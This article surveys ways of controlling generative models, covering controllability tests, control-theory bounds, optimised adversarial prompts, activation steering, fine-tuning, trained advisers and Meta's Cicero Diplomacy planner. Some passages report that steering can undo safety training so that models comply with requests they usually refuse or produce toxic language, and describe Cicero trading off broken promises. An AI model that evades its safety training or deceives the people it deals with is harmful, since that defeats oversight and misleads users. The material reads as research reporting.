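This approach failed near the top of the scale. When the program requested 96.31%, Qwen3-4B began with a pompous paragraph that scored 99.72%. It then wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once". The program's feedback was that this was still too formal, so the model changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once". The test counts all these replies as successes because they were within the tolerance of 0.1, but the model failed to make a finer adjustment.

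Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, without giving them examples. Larger models covered more of the formality scale, but calibration improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14B model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average. Completely random scores would miss by 1/3 on average, the average distance between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The 14B model's scores rose and fell with the requests, but its average error was no better than that of a model that ignored them and always wrote at a formality of 0.5, which would also miss by 0.25.

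Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B was the best of the three models at formality, but when the task was to write sentences with a given average word length, its controllable set covered only 7% of the range, compared with 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 61% for Gemma3-4B. Qwen3-4B often fell back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". The prompt may have contributed to the poor results. One of its five examples gives the average word length of "Stop redistribution!" as ten letters instead of nine, and the models did worst when asked for long words.

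In another task, the program asked for an odd or an even number. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind but still failed the controllability test, because its answers depended on how the conversation had opened. Under the strict rule, a model fails if there is even one opening after which it never gives one of the two answers, and this can happen even when its average is high.

Other researchers, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), found in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that plain requests work fairly well when the goal is easy to recognise. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on requests at three levels of detail. A general request might ask for enthusiasm, a more specific one for celebratory emphasis, and the most specific one for the word "hooray". Another language model graded the replies from 0 to 4 on how well they expressed the requested idea, followed the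 instruction and read as fluent text. With Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored around 3 at every level. A detailed request is therefore not necessarily difficult, because the model may be able to check its output easily, as it can for "hooray" but not for a story that should be 25.65% formal.

### Objects and colours in images

Cheng and colleagues ran similar tests on models that generate images from text. They asked for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, covering 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with an object detector. The best model, FLUX-s, produced more objects when the prompt asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9. But its typical error was about 3.5 objects, so a user who asked for six apples might well get nine or ten. The errors also varied a lot with the kind of object.

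The models did worse at placing one object in a corner or at the centre, and tended to put it in the centre regardless of the prompt. FLUX-s could place the object in all five positions, but often put it in the wrong one.

FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced images at every level of colour saturation, so they passed the coverage test, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* calls this gap between reachability and calibration the starkest in the results.

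A model can pass the coverage test and still ignore the request, because the test only records which outputs appear. Coverage is still useful if the model always gives the same image for the same prompt. An operator could try every request from 0% to 100% and write down what each one produces. If asking for 37% produces an image at 80%, she can ask for 37% whenever she wants that image. If the model chooses at random, her list will be useless the next time she runs it.

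### What the results apply to

Cheng and colleagues say that each guarantee holds only for the system they tested, which includes the model, the kinds of input, the opening lines and the measure. Adding five examples to the prompt changed the result for Gemma3-4B from partly to fully controllable. An engineer who rewrites a prompt or scores formality in a different way has to run the test again. The test also doesn't explain why a model fails.

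The experiments used only prompts as control inputs, although the same mathematics would apply to activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers as it runs. The language models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and The Decoder notes that the study left out the frontier models many people use every day. Amo Alonso and Pavone's tutorial appeared in November 2026, ten months after *GenCtrl*, and still used the Gemma3-4B result as its example. Results improved with size, which gives some reason to expect better coverage from the largest models. But calibration levelled off above 4 billion weights, so it is hard to predict how closely they would follow a request.

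### Two theories from 2023

Control theory had reached language models three years earlier, in two papers that disagreed about what a model should be able to reach.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a user could steer a chatbot into any "state of mind". It excludes gibberish, which makes up almost all possible strings of tokens, and defines controllability over meanings. A meaning is a set of sentences that some function treats as equivalent, such as "the hotel is full" and "there are no rooms left". A sentence is meaningful if someone could build it from pieces of text found on the internet. A model is well trained if every sentence it produces with more than some minimum probability is meaningful. It is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes it almost certain to produce that sentence within a limited number of steps.

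Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot that attends to its user's words is controllable over meanings. An adversary could therefore steer it to any meaning, though its designers could use the same theory to keep it away from toxic ones. This conclusion depends on the assumption that each meaning a chatbot can produce corresponds to effectively one meaning that a user can put in. They could not check this assumption by exhaustive search.

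They also proved two conditions that don't rely on the postulate. To control the last few tokens of a conversation, someone must be able to produce every possible next token by changing the earlier text, though this may not be enough. Control is guaranteed if replacing one particular token, with everything else fixed, produces each possible next token exactly once. Real models probably don't meet this second condition, since many different words in the same place will lead to the same next word.

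Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, thought that the restriction to meaningful sentences made the theory hard to use, and allowed any string of tokens as an input or an output. They proved a limit on self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Some of the tokens are fixed, and the user controls *k* others. Consider what the layer would output for the fixed tokens alone, and take the part of this that points at right angles to the desired output. The user's tokens have to cancel that part. If **y**⊥ is its value at one position, the desired output is unreachable whenever

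‖**y**⊥‖ > *k*γ, where γ = (*e*^α / *g*) σ_v *M*_u

Here γ and α are unrelated to the tolerance and the failure share in *GenCtrl*. *M*_u is the length of the longest vector the user may supply, and σ_v is the most the layer can stretch a vector when it passes on its content. *g* measures how strongly the fixed tokens attend to one another, and α grows with the size of the token vectors and of the weights that direct attention. If ‖**y**⊥‖ is 1.5 and γ is 0.2, for instance, seven tokens can cancel at most 1.4, so no input of seven tokens or fewer will work, but one of eight might.

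The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) concludes from the theorem that longer inputs let a user reach more outputs. However, the theorem can only rule outputs out, and it covers a single self-attention layer, while a language model has dozens of layers with other operations between them. The exponential factor *e*^α can also make the limit so loose that it excludes very few outputs.

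Bhargava and colleagues then tested three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. For each of 5,000 short Wikipedia passages, they searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make the actual next token the model's top choice. They succeeded more than 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew the target at random from Falcon-7b's whole vocabulary, they succeeded only 46% of the time. These rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed prompts that work. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely one.

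### When some input works but a plain request does not

The 97% success rate can't be compared directly with the figure of half the formality scale, because the two results measure different things. Bhargava and colleagues counted a success if they could find one prompt, optimised for a single passage, that produced a single target token. The prompt could be a string that no person would think of writing, and it might not work on another passage. Cheng and colleagues used the same wording for every request, varying only the number in it and the opening of the conversation, and measured the whole reply.

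*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that in many common network designs, with almost any weights, every possible output has some input that produces it. This undercuts the hope that safety training could make harmful outputs impossible. But a proof that an input exists need not show how to find it, so the result gives little help to an operator who needs one plain request that works for hotels she hasn't thought of.

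The best evidence on plain requests to larger models comes from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), which predates *GenCtrl*. The researchers asked models including GPT-4.1 and Llama3.3-70B to rewrite texts, with instructions such as "make this slightly more formal". They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so errors in a scoring network could not affect the results. Each of the 2,048 requests specified changes to three of these properties and left the fourth alone.

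They treated each text as a point with four coordinates between 0 and 1, and split the model's error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the total movement. For example, suppose a user asks for a text to be made harder to read by 0.4 with no other change, and the model makes it harder by 0.3 and also more formal by 0.3. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The total movement is about 0.42, so the side effects are 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

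Llama3.3-70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718, so it typically changed the text about as much in directions nobody had requested as in the requested one. Its median distance from the target was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the target levels at random. Size reduced miscalibration more than side effects. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8B version of Llama3.1 to 0.455 in the 70B version, but side effects remained high in every family of models, including GPT. Telling the models not to change anything else didn't help. These models are no longer among the strongest, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

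Chang and colleagues also sampled many replies to the same request and kept the one closest to the target. This reduced the error substantially, so the models could often produce a much better rewrite than their first. But it could take as many as 128 attempts, and a program could choose among them only because the four properties had formulas. An operator could use this method to keep a hotel letter under 100 words, but to get the most polite of 128 letters, she would need a measure of politeness that she trusted.

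## Comparing prompts, fine-tuning and internal activations as means of control

Cheng and colleagues used only prompts as control inputs in their tests. Someone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune the model or change its activations as it runs. In direct comparisons so far, prompts have mostly worked better than these methods. If either method gave much finer control than a prompt, engineers would have a good reason to build agents from open-weight models, even when closed ones were more capable.

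### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model's output by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations. The simplest version, difference-in-means, has five steps:

1. Collect some texts that have a property and some that lack it, such as polite and blunt hotel letters.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each set, then subtract the blunt average from the polite one. The difference is the steering vector **v**.
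4. While the model writes a new letter, replace each activation **h** at that layer with **h**′ = **h** + α**v**.
5. Try several values of the strength α and keep the one that gives the best letters.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two polite letters give (5, 0, 6) and (3, 2, 6), and two blunt ones give (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1). The averages are (4, 1, 6) and (1, 1, 2), so **v** = (3, 0, 4). If the activation during a new letter is (2, 5, 1), then α = 0.5 changes it to (3.5, 5, 3) and α = 2 changes it to (8, 5, 9). A negative α would make the letter blunter.

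Steering can cause errors because later layers also use these numbers for other purposes. Suppose the first number is also the score for "Tuesday" and the third is the score for "Wednesday" when the model writes the arrival date. Without steering, the scores are 2 and 1, so the model picks Tuesday 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. This falls to 62% at α = 0.5 and to 27% at α = 2, where the letter is very polite but probably gives the wrong day.

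### The AxBench comparison

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a single task, in which the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into its replies. They used two layers in each of two open-weight Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts, such as code with syntax errors, from a published list.

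Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score reduces it sharply. A reply with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a fluent reply that expresses the concept and ignores the instruction scores 0.

For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the program put it before the instruction. The other methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues also tried 14 strengths, picked the best on half the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

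| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained edit | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | All the weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | Activations, through a difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
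| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, through a discovered feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers had hoped these features would work as ready-made controls, but the features scored low.

Prompting improved a lot with the larger model, while the other methods improved little or got worse. Larger models follow instructions better, which directly helps prompting. The gap could therefore be even wider for the strongest commercial models, but outsiders can't test this because they can't access the activations. Even the best result was only 1.07 out of 2, so none of the methods was reliable.

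Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method recognises a concept in a text. A linear probe, which learns a direction in the activations that separates texts with the concept from texts without it, was among the best. Given one text of each kind, it ranked the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time. But steering with the same direction scored only 0.10 out of 2, so a direction that detects a concept well may still fail to control the model's output.

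### Why strong steering damages other abilities

Raising the strength made replies less relevant to the instruction with every steering method in *AxBench*. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let *B* be the probability of a good reply minus the probability of a bad one, so that it runs from −1 to 1, and let *B*₀ be its value without steering. If the vector cleanly separates good replies from bad ones in the model's last layer, then

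*B* ≥ tanh(*k*α + artanh *B*₀)

where *k* depends on how wide the separation is and how much of the added vector reaches the last layer. For moderate values of *B*₀, this rises roughly in a straight line at first and then levels off near 1.

Helpfulness is the probability *P* of answering an unrelated question correctly. With some constants grouped together, Wolf and colleagues' limit is

*P* ≤ *P*₀ / (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) *a*(1 + *b*α²))

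where *P*₀ is the probability without steering, *a* is at most 1 and *b* grows with the amount of disturbance. The limit holds with high probability rather than always.

The strength is squared because steering shifts the scores of unrelated answers more or less at random. Suppose two wrong answers each have a weight of 1, and steering raises one score by *s* and lowers the other by *s*. Their combined weight becomes *e*ˢ + *e*⁻ˢ. For *s* = 0.1 that is 2.01, so the two changes almost cancel. For *s* = 2 it is 7.52, because one weight rises by far more than the other falls, and the correct answer becomes less likely.

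The table shows both limits for a model that starts with *B*₀ = −0.5 and *P*₀ = 0.9, with all constants set to 1 for illustration.

| Strength α | Behaviour at least | Helpfulness at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 0.5 improves behaviour by 0.45 and lowers helpfulness by 0.02. Raising it from 2 to 4 improves behaviour by only 0.10 and lowers helpfulness by about 0.30. Wolf and colleagues found the same general pattern when they steered models towards harmless or non-racist answers and tested them on general knowledge and coding. Weak steering can therefore be worthwhile, but the low scores in *AxBench* suggest that it isn't enough to produce many concepts at all.

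### Better steering methods

Sparse autoencoders did badly in *AxBench* partly because software had labeled their features poorly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. For several forums, features chosen this way steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompts still did better, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model.

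*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Some recent methods beat a good prompt on *AxBench*'s score. One of them, A-PSR, learns both a vector and how strongly to apply it at each token. Yang and colleagues also measured changes in the model's knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but made these other measures worse by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had more side effects overall. The overall measure gives every side effect equal weight, and some methods beat the prompt on particular abilities, so an operator who cares about only one ability might prefer one of those methods.

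Steering vectors were also less reliable when the language changed. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English instructions, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, the prompt kept all of its improvement in the overall score, A-PSR kept 92% and difference-in-means kept 46%. With difference-in-means, the concept still appeared about as strongly, but the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled.

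### Fine-tuning for precision

Fine-tuning can improve precision more than these rankings suggest if the training rewards it. One reason for the side effects that Chang and colleagues measured in rewritten texts is that the models link some properties, such as reading difficulty and formality. When asked to make a text harder to read and less formal, Llama3.3-70B had a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 when asked to make it harder to read and more formal.

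They then trained the much smaller Llama3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on only two properties, reading difficulty and formality, with a higher reward the closer a rewrite came to its target. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for choosing the best of 128 attempts from the untrained model. Miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's side effects were low partly because it copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which it no longer did after training.

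When Chang and colleagues rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, the side effects nearly vanished, but miscalibration rose to 1.463. Avoiding unwanted changes in formality doesn't help a user who asked for a harder text if the model fails to make the text harder.

### How many instructions a model can follow at once

A prompt can contain many requests, and models used to lose track of them quickly. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when there were 500. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this and related work and describes three patterns of decline. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly,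 GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined exponentially. With 150 to 200 words, models missed the later words in the list noticeably more often than the early ones.

The limit has since risen considerably. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test. According to its report, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, current models included all 500 words, so the company had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words on a list of 5,000, though it did worse at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

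Including a word is an unusually easy instruction, though. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used 36 kinds of requirement, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter, and checked each with ordinary code. GPT-5.5 was again the best of the 15 models, but it met all the requirements less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three requirements or fewer.

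The two results are compatible because Arize measured the share of words included, while Vasileva required complete success. If a model has an independent 99% chance of including each of 500 words, it will include all of them in only 0.7% of its reports. Seven independent requirements that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed together only 48% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. Each added requirement reduced success about twice as much for requirements about the structure of the whole text as for those about individual words.

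Asking the models to plan first didn't help. Having them correct their own work, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle only one or two more requirements. Getting models to meet each requirement more reliably would help, and fine-tuning may do this. Kutomanov describes a project called RECAST, in which training on examples with many constraints made models better at following complex instructions. An operator can also shorten the list of requirements by giving some of the work to ordinary code, such as a program that adds the booking reference and dates to a hotel letter.

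### Training a helper instead of the model

An operator with only black-box access to a model, without its weights or gradients, can't fine-tune it, but she can train another model to advise it. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a small open-weight model to write advice for each task and add that advice to the frozen main model's prompt. In a variant for harder tasks, the main model makes a first attempt, the adviser comments on it and the main model revises. If the final result is good, reinforcement learning makes the adviser more likely to give similar advice.

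On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini answered 64.8% correctly without help. An untrained adviser reduced this to 52.0%, and training the adviser raised it to 76.8%. Asawa and colleagues then paired the trained adviser with GPT-5.2, which had not been used in its training, and accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test contained only 25 questions, so these figures are rough. In a programming task, the adviser cut the average number of steps Gemini 3 Pro took by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, without reducing the share of problems solved. The paper's abstract gives 24.6%, but that figure matches the smaller Gemini model used in training.

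An adviser helps most when it can learn something the main model lacks. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, a trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. GPT-5, which scored 46.2 without the adviser, improved only to 47.8. But even a very capable model lacks information about a user's unstated preferences. When GPT-5 wrote reviews and other texts for particular users, trained advisers raised its average rewards from 40–60% to at least 85%.

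Training an adviser on 200 examples for 20 passes, with eight attempts per example in each pass, takes 32,000 calls to the main model. Asawa and colleagues therefore trained advisers with cheap models and transferred them to expensive ones. They found no loss of performance on benchmarks outside the training task. An operator can also read the advice, unlike a steering vector. However, the main model can still ignore or misunderstand the advice.

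Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seer*, leave the agent's proposals alone and choose among them. Seer is meant for small research agents that run on a user's own device and look for answers on the web. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's frozen model proposes several next actions, such as a search or a page to read.
2. A second model, the simulator, predicts what each action would return.
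3. A third model, the estimator, scores how promising the agent's record would look with that prediction added.
4. After exploring some of these imagined paths further, the program carries out the action it has explored most, and adds only the real response to the record.

The simulator and the estimator learn from records of real research by several agents. In a successful run, each stage gets a label of γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps left and γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9, a stage five steps before the correct answer gets 0.59. Every stage of an unsuccessful run gets 0. Once trained, the two models can guide other agents that use the same tools.

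On GAIA, a test of questions that require research with tools, Seer raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 13.6% to 41.7% and of Qwen3.5-9B from 22.3% to 50.5%. The average gains over several benchmarks were smaller, from 8.3% to 18.8% for the 4B model and from 14.2% to 25.2% for the 9B model. An earlier method called RAP, which uses a prompted language model to imagine outcomes, did not improve on the unassisted agents. This suggests that the gains came from the helpers' training and not from looking ahead alone.

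The guidance needs extra memory and computation on the user's device, and the estimator's scores are not calibrated probabilities of success. Zhou and colleagues found that errors in prediction and scoring limit the benefit of a wider search, as expected from the optimizer's curse. Seer also can't choose a good action if the agent never proposes it.

### What deeper access adds to a good prompt

Access to activations seems to help most when a model's training conflicts with the request. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports results for 23 behaviours on nine models. On average, prompts scored 80.3 out of 100, a fixed steering vector 74.8 and steering that adapts to the input 84.1. But prompts usually did as well or better on ordinary requests. For replying in Japanese, they scored 94.8 and adaptive steering 92.2. For humour,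 the scores were 83.9 and 75.8.

Adaptive steering led only because of two behaviours that safety training discourages. It scored 90.5 at getting models to comply with requests they would normally refuse, while prompts scored 8.4. For toxic language, the scores were 61.0 and 15.4. Without these two behaviours, prompts would lead by 86.8 to 84.8. Steering is valuable to researchers, including the Anthropic team that subtracted the vector associated with recognising tests, and equally valuable to anyone who wants to undo the safety training of an open-weight model. The operator of a travel agent has less to gain, because she mostly wants letters that the model would write without steering.

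With steering, she could raise the strength α gradually, but α has no natural scale. An α of 0.5 doesn't make a letter 50% polite, and a setting that works for one concept or language may work badly for another. To calibrate α, she would again need a trusted measure of politeness. With such a measure she could also fine-tune the model, which reduced the error by more than half in Chang and colleagues' experiment, or train an adviser if she had no access to the weights.

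None of these methods supplies a contract, so the operator still needs a program that checks each letter before it goes out.

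## Cicero: a planner that controls a dialogue model

The planner in the imaginary travel agent has to steer the letter-writing model with prompts, because nobody trained that model to work with a planner. Researchers at Meta did train a dialogue model this way for Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Cicero's planner, trained partly by playing against itself, chooses moves and passes them to the dialogue model, which has 2.7 billion weights and writes messages to the other players. Filters then discard many of the messages that don't fit the plan.

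### The game

Each player commands one of seven European powers and goes by its name. The map has 75 regions, 34 of them with supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. In the league where Cicero played, games stopped after eight game years if nobody had won. Each player then scored in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held.

On each turn, players exchange private messages in pairs, then simultaneously submit one order for each of their armies and fleets. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Two units with equal support usually block each other, so a player rarely gets far without help. Players can promise each other anything, but their promises aren't binding.

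### What an intent contains

Bakhtin and colleagues fine-tuned a language model trained on internet text on nearly 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. Imitation alone would have produced a model that negotiates roughly as well as the people it copies. They wanted messages that served a better plan, so they added a control input called an intent, which lists orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to, for the current turn and a short period after it.

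In an example from Meta's *CICERO* (2022), Cicero plays France, and the intent is for England to support a French move into Burgundy. The dialogue model might then write to England, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

More exactly, a message has intent *z* if *z* is the most likely set of actions by its sender and recipient, assuming they exchange no further messages. The dialogue model learns the probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) of a message *y*, where *x* contains the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far. During play, the planner influences the message by choosing *z*, without having to write English. The dialogue model therefore doesn't need to work out which moves are legal or good.

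The team considered richer intents, which could have made a message focus on some of the moves, discuss a third player's moves or take a particular tone. They decided against these partly because they are harder to label in human messages. Choosing them would also have been harder for the planner, which can estimate the value of a move but has no comparable way to value a friendly tone. Finally, a more detailed intent is more likely to differ from anything in the training data, so the dialogue model may respond to it unpredictably.

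### Labelling the training messages

The human messages came without intents, so the team had to add them. The simplest label would be the orders the two players submitted at the end of the turn. But if a player writes "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacks, the model would learn from this label to deny an attack when its intent is to attack. An honest message can also get the wrong label, because its sender may change plans later in the turn.

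Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict players' orders from their conversations, and used its predictions as labels. To label a message, they gave this model only the conversation up to that point. They also inserted an invented message from each player, "I've entered those orders", so that the model would treat the latest proposal as settled.

They wanted to train the labelling model on honest conversations, so they used a dialogue model to estimate, for each turn, how likely a player was to complain at the start of the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates.

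To test the labels, the team marked by hand the orders mentioned in 194 messages and counted how often the predictions contained those orders.

| Labelling method | Predictions containing the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic prediction model | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Adding the invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Removing turns that probably contained lies | 97% |

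The last improvement amounts to about eight messages, so the benefit of removing lies is less certain than the benefit of the whole procedure.

The labels describe what a message conveys, whether or not its writer meant it. A false promise to stay out of Belgium is labeled with an intent in which the player stays out. When the planner supplies a real plan to stay out, the dialogue model writes what a person would write to convey that plan. Much of Cicero's limited honesty comes from this choice of labels.

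The team then trained the dialogue model on the messages and their labels together. Because the intent helps predict the next message, the model learned to use it through ordinary training, without a hand-written rule. Intents reduced the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, from 7.94 to 7.70. Prompting, by contrast, relies on a model's existing ability to follow instructions.

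### How the planner chooses a move

The planner has to predict what six people will do, and a model that only imitates people is easy to mislead. In one test position, such a model gave a 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. The team then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had never agreed. The model now gave an 85% probability that the army would go to Belgium. People usually send such thanks only after an agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

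A program trained only by self-play, meaning games against itself, has a different weakness, which is that it can develop habits that human allies don't share or understand. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used self-play with a penalty for moving too far from human behaviour. The self-play games included no conversations, because simulating them would have taken a huge amount of computation. The training produced a function *u* that estimates a player's expected share of the final score. When the team replaced it with one learned only from human games, Cicero's average score against six imitation programs fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

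To predict another player, the planner starts with τ(*a*), the probability that a human would choose action *a* given the board and the conversation. It then moves the prediction towards actions that would benefit the player:

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

*Q*(*a*) is the player's expected score from the action, and λ controls how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose England has promised to retreat, so τ is 0.9 for retreating and 0.1 for attacking, but attacking would raise England's expected score from 0.20 to 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack is 15%. With λ = 0.01, it is 94%. Cicero uses a range of λ values because some players keep their word more than others. In the full method, the players' predicted choices also affect one another's expected scores, so the planner repeats the calculation many times.

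For its own move, Cicero chooses the action that maximises

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that a human in Cicero's position would choose *a* after the same conversations. A human who has promised a move is more likely to play it, so a promise raises τ for that move. Suppose Cicero has promised one move and is evaluating a different one that would break the promise.

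| Move | *u* | τ | *u* + 0.003 log τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.298 |
| Break it for a small gain | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.296 |
| Break it for a larger gain | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.306 |

Cicero would keep the promise in the first comparison and break it in the second. The two options are equal when breaking the promise is worth about 0.312, so in this example Cicero would give up just under 0.012, or 1.2% of the total score, to keep its promise. That amount doesn't depend on how much breaking it would hurt the ally. The function *u* may capture some retaliation because its inputs include recent moves, but they don't include the messages, so it can't distinguish a betrayal from an attack on someone who expected it.

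### From plan to message

During play, the parts work together as follows:

1. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, the planner recalculates its predictions and Cicero's best move.
2. That move becomes Cicero's part of the intent.
3. For the recipient's part, the planner looks for moves that the recipient might plausibly make and that people might plausibly discuss in that situation. It picks the one that would help Cicero most.
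4. A model that imitates humans fills in both players' moves for later turns.
5. The dialogue model writes a message based on the intent, and the filters accept or reject it.
6. When the negotiation period ends, Cicero submits the orders from its latest plan.

To test how well this controlled the messages, two expert players rated what three versions of the model wrote in 126 situations. Both were on the team, but they didn't know which version wrote each message. They rated the messages before filtering.

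| Version | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the board and recent moves | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With intents as well | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Mistakes about the board fell most when the model was given information about the board. Adding intents cut the number of messages that contradicted the plan from 21 to 9. The first version wasn't given the plan, yet 76% of its messages were consistent with it, probably because a vague message such as "What are you thinking this turn?" fits almost any plan. The ratings therefore measure how often a message avoided contradicting the plan, which is easier than conveying it.

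### Filtering the messages

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so even a low error rate could make it lose allies. Its developers added several filters, which they could build because a filter can reject bad messages without being able to write good ones.

The largest is a group of 16 classifiers that detect nonsense. The team trained them to tell real messages from corrupted ones, such as "Move to Paris this turn" changed to "Move to Picardy this turn". The classifiers rejected about 53% of the messages that the dialogue model produced in league games.

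Another filter checks for messages that contradict the intent. It uses a model that predicts moves from conversations, and compares the probability the model gives Cicero's planned move with and without the message. If the plan is to enter Holland, the message "I'll stay out of Holland" should make that move less likely. The filter rejects any message that lowers the probability by more than a small threshold.

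On 1,013 messages that experts had checked, this filter caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the intent (65%) and removed 24% of all messages. With so few contradictions, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and the team had also chosen the threshold using the same messages. The filter also removed roughly 240 other messages. Losing these mattered less because the dialogue model can write another message, and an expert who examined the filter's work found that many of the rejected messages were poor anyway. Filtering reduced the share of messages that contradicted the intent from about 2% to 0.9%, or roughly one per game at Cicero's usual rate of writing.

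This filter is much weaker than an exact verifier, because it relies on another trained model to judge what a message implies.

A third filter estimates how each message would change the recipient's behaviour and whether the change would help Cicero. When eight candidate messages differ enough in value, the filter discards the worst three. When experts had a preference, they preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62% of the time.

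### How much the dialogue helped

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The opponents didn't know they were playing against a program, and only one mentioned suspecting this in the chat after a game.

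It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the intents, because Bakhtin and colleagues report no league games without them. They did test other versions against programs. Against six imitation programs, Cicero scored 32.0% with intents and 35.5% without intents or filters. Many friendly messages could easily sway the imitation programs, and the version without filters could send more of them. Against six copies of Cicero, removing the intents made almost no difference. Neither group of opponents is a good substitute for people, so these results don't show that intents were useless.

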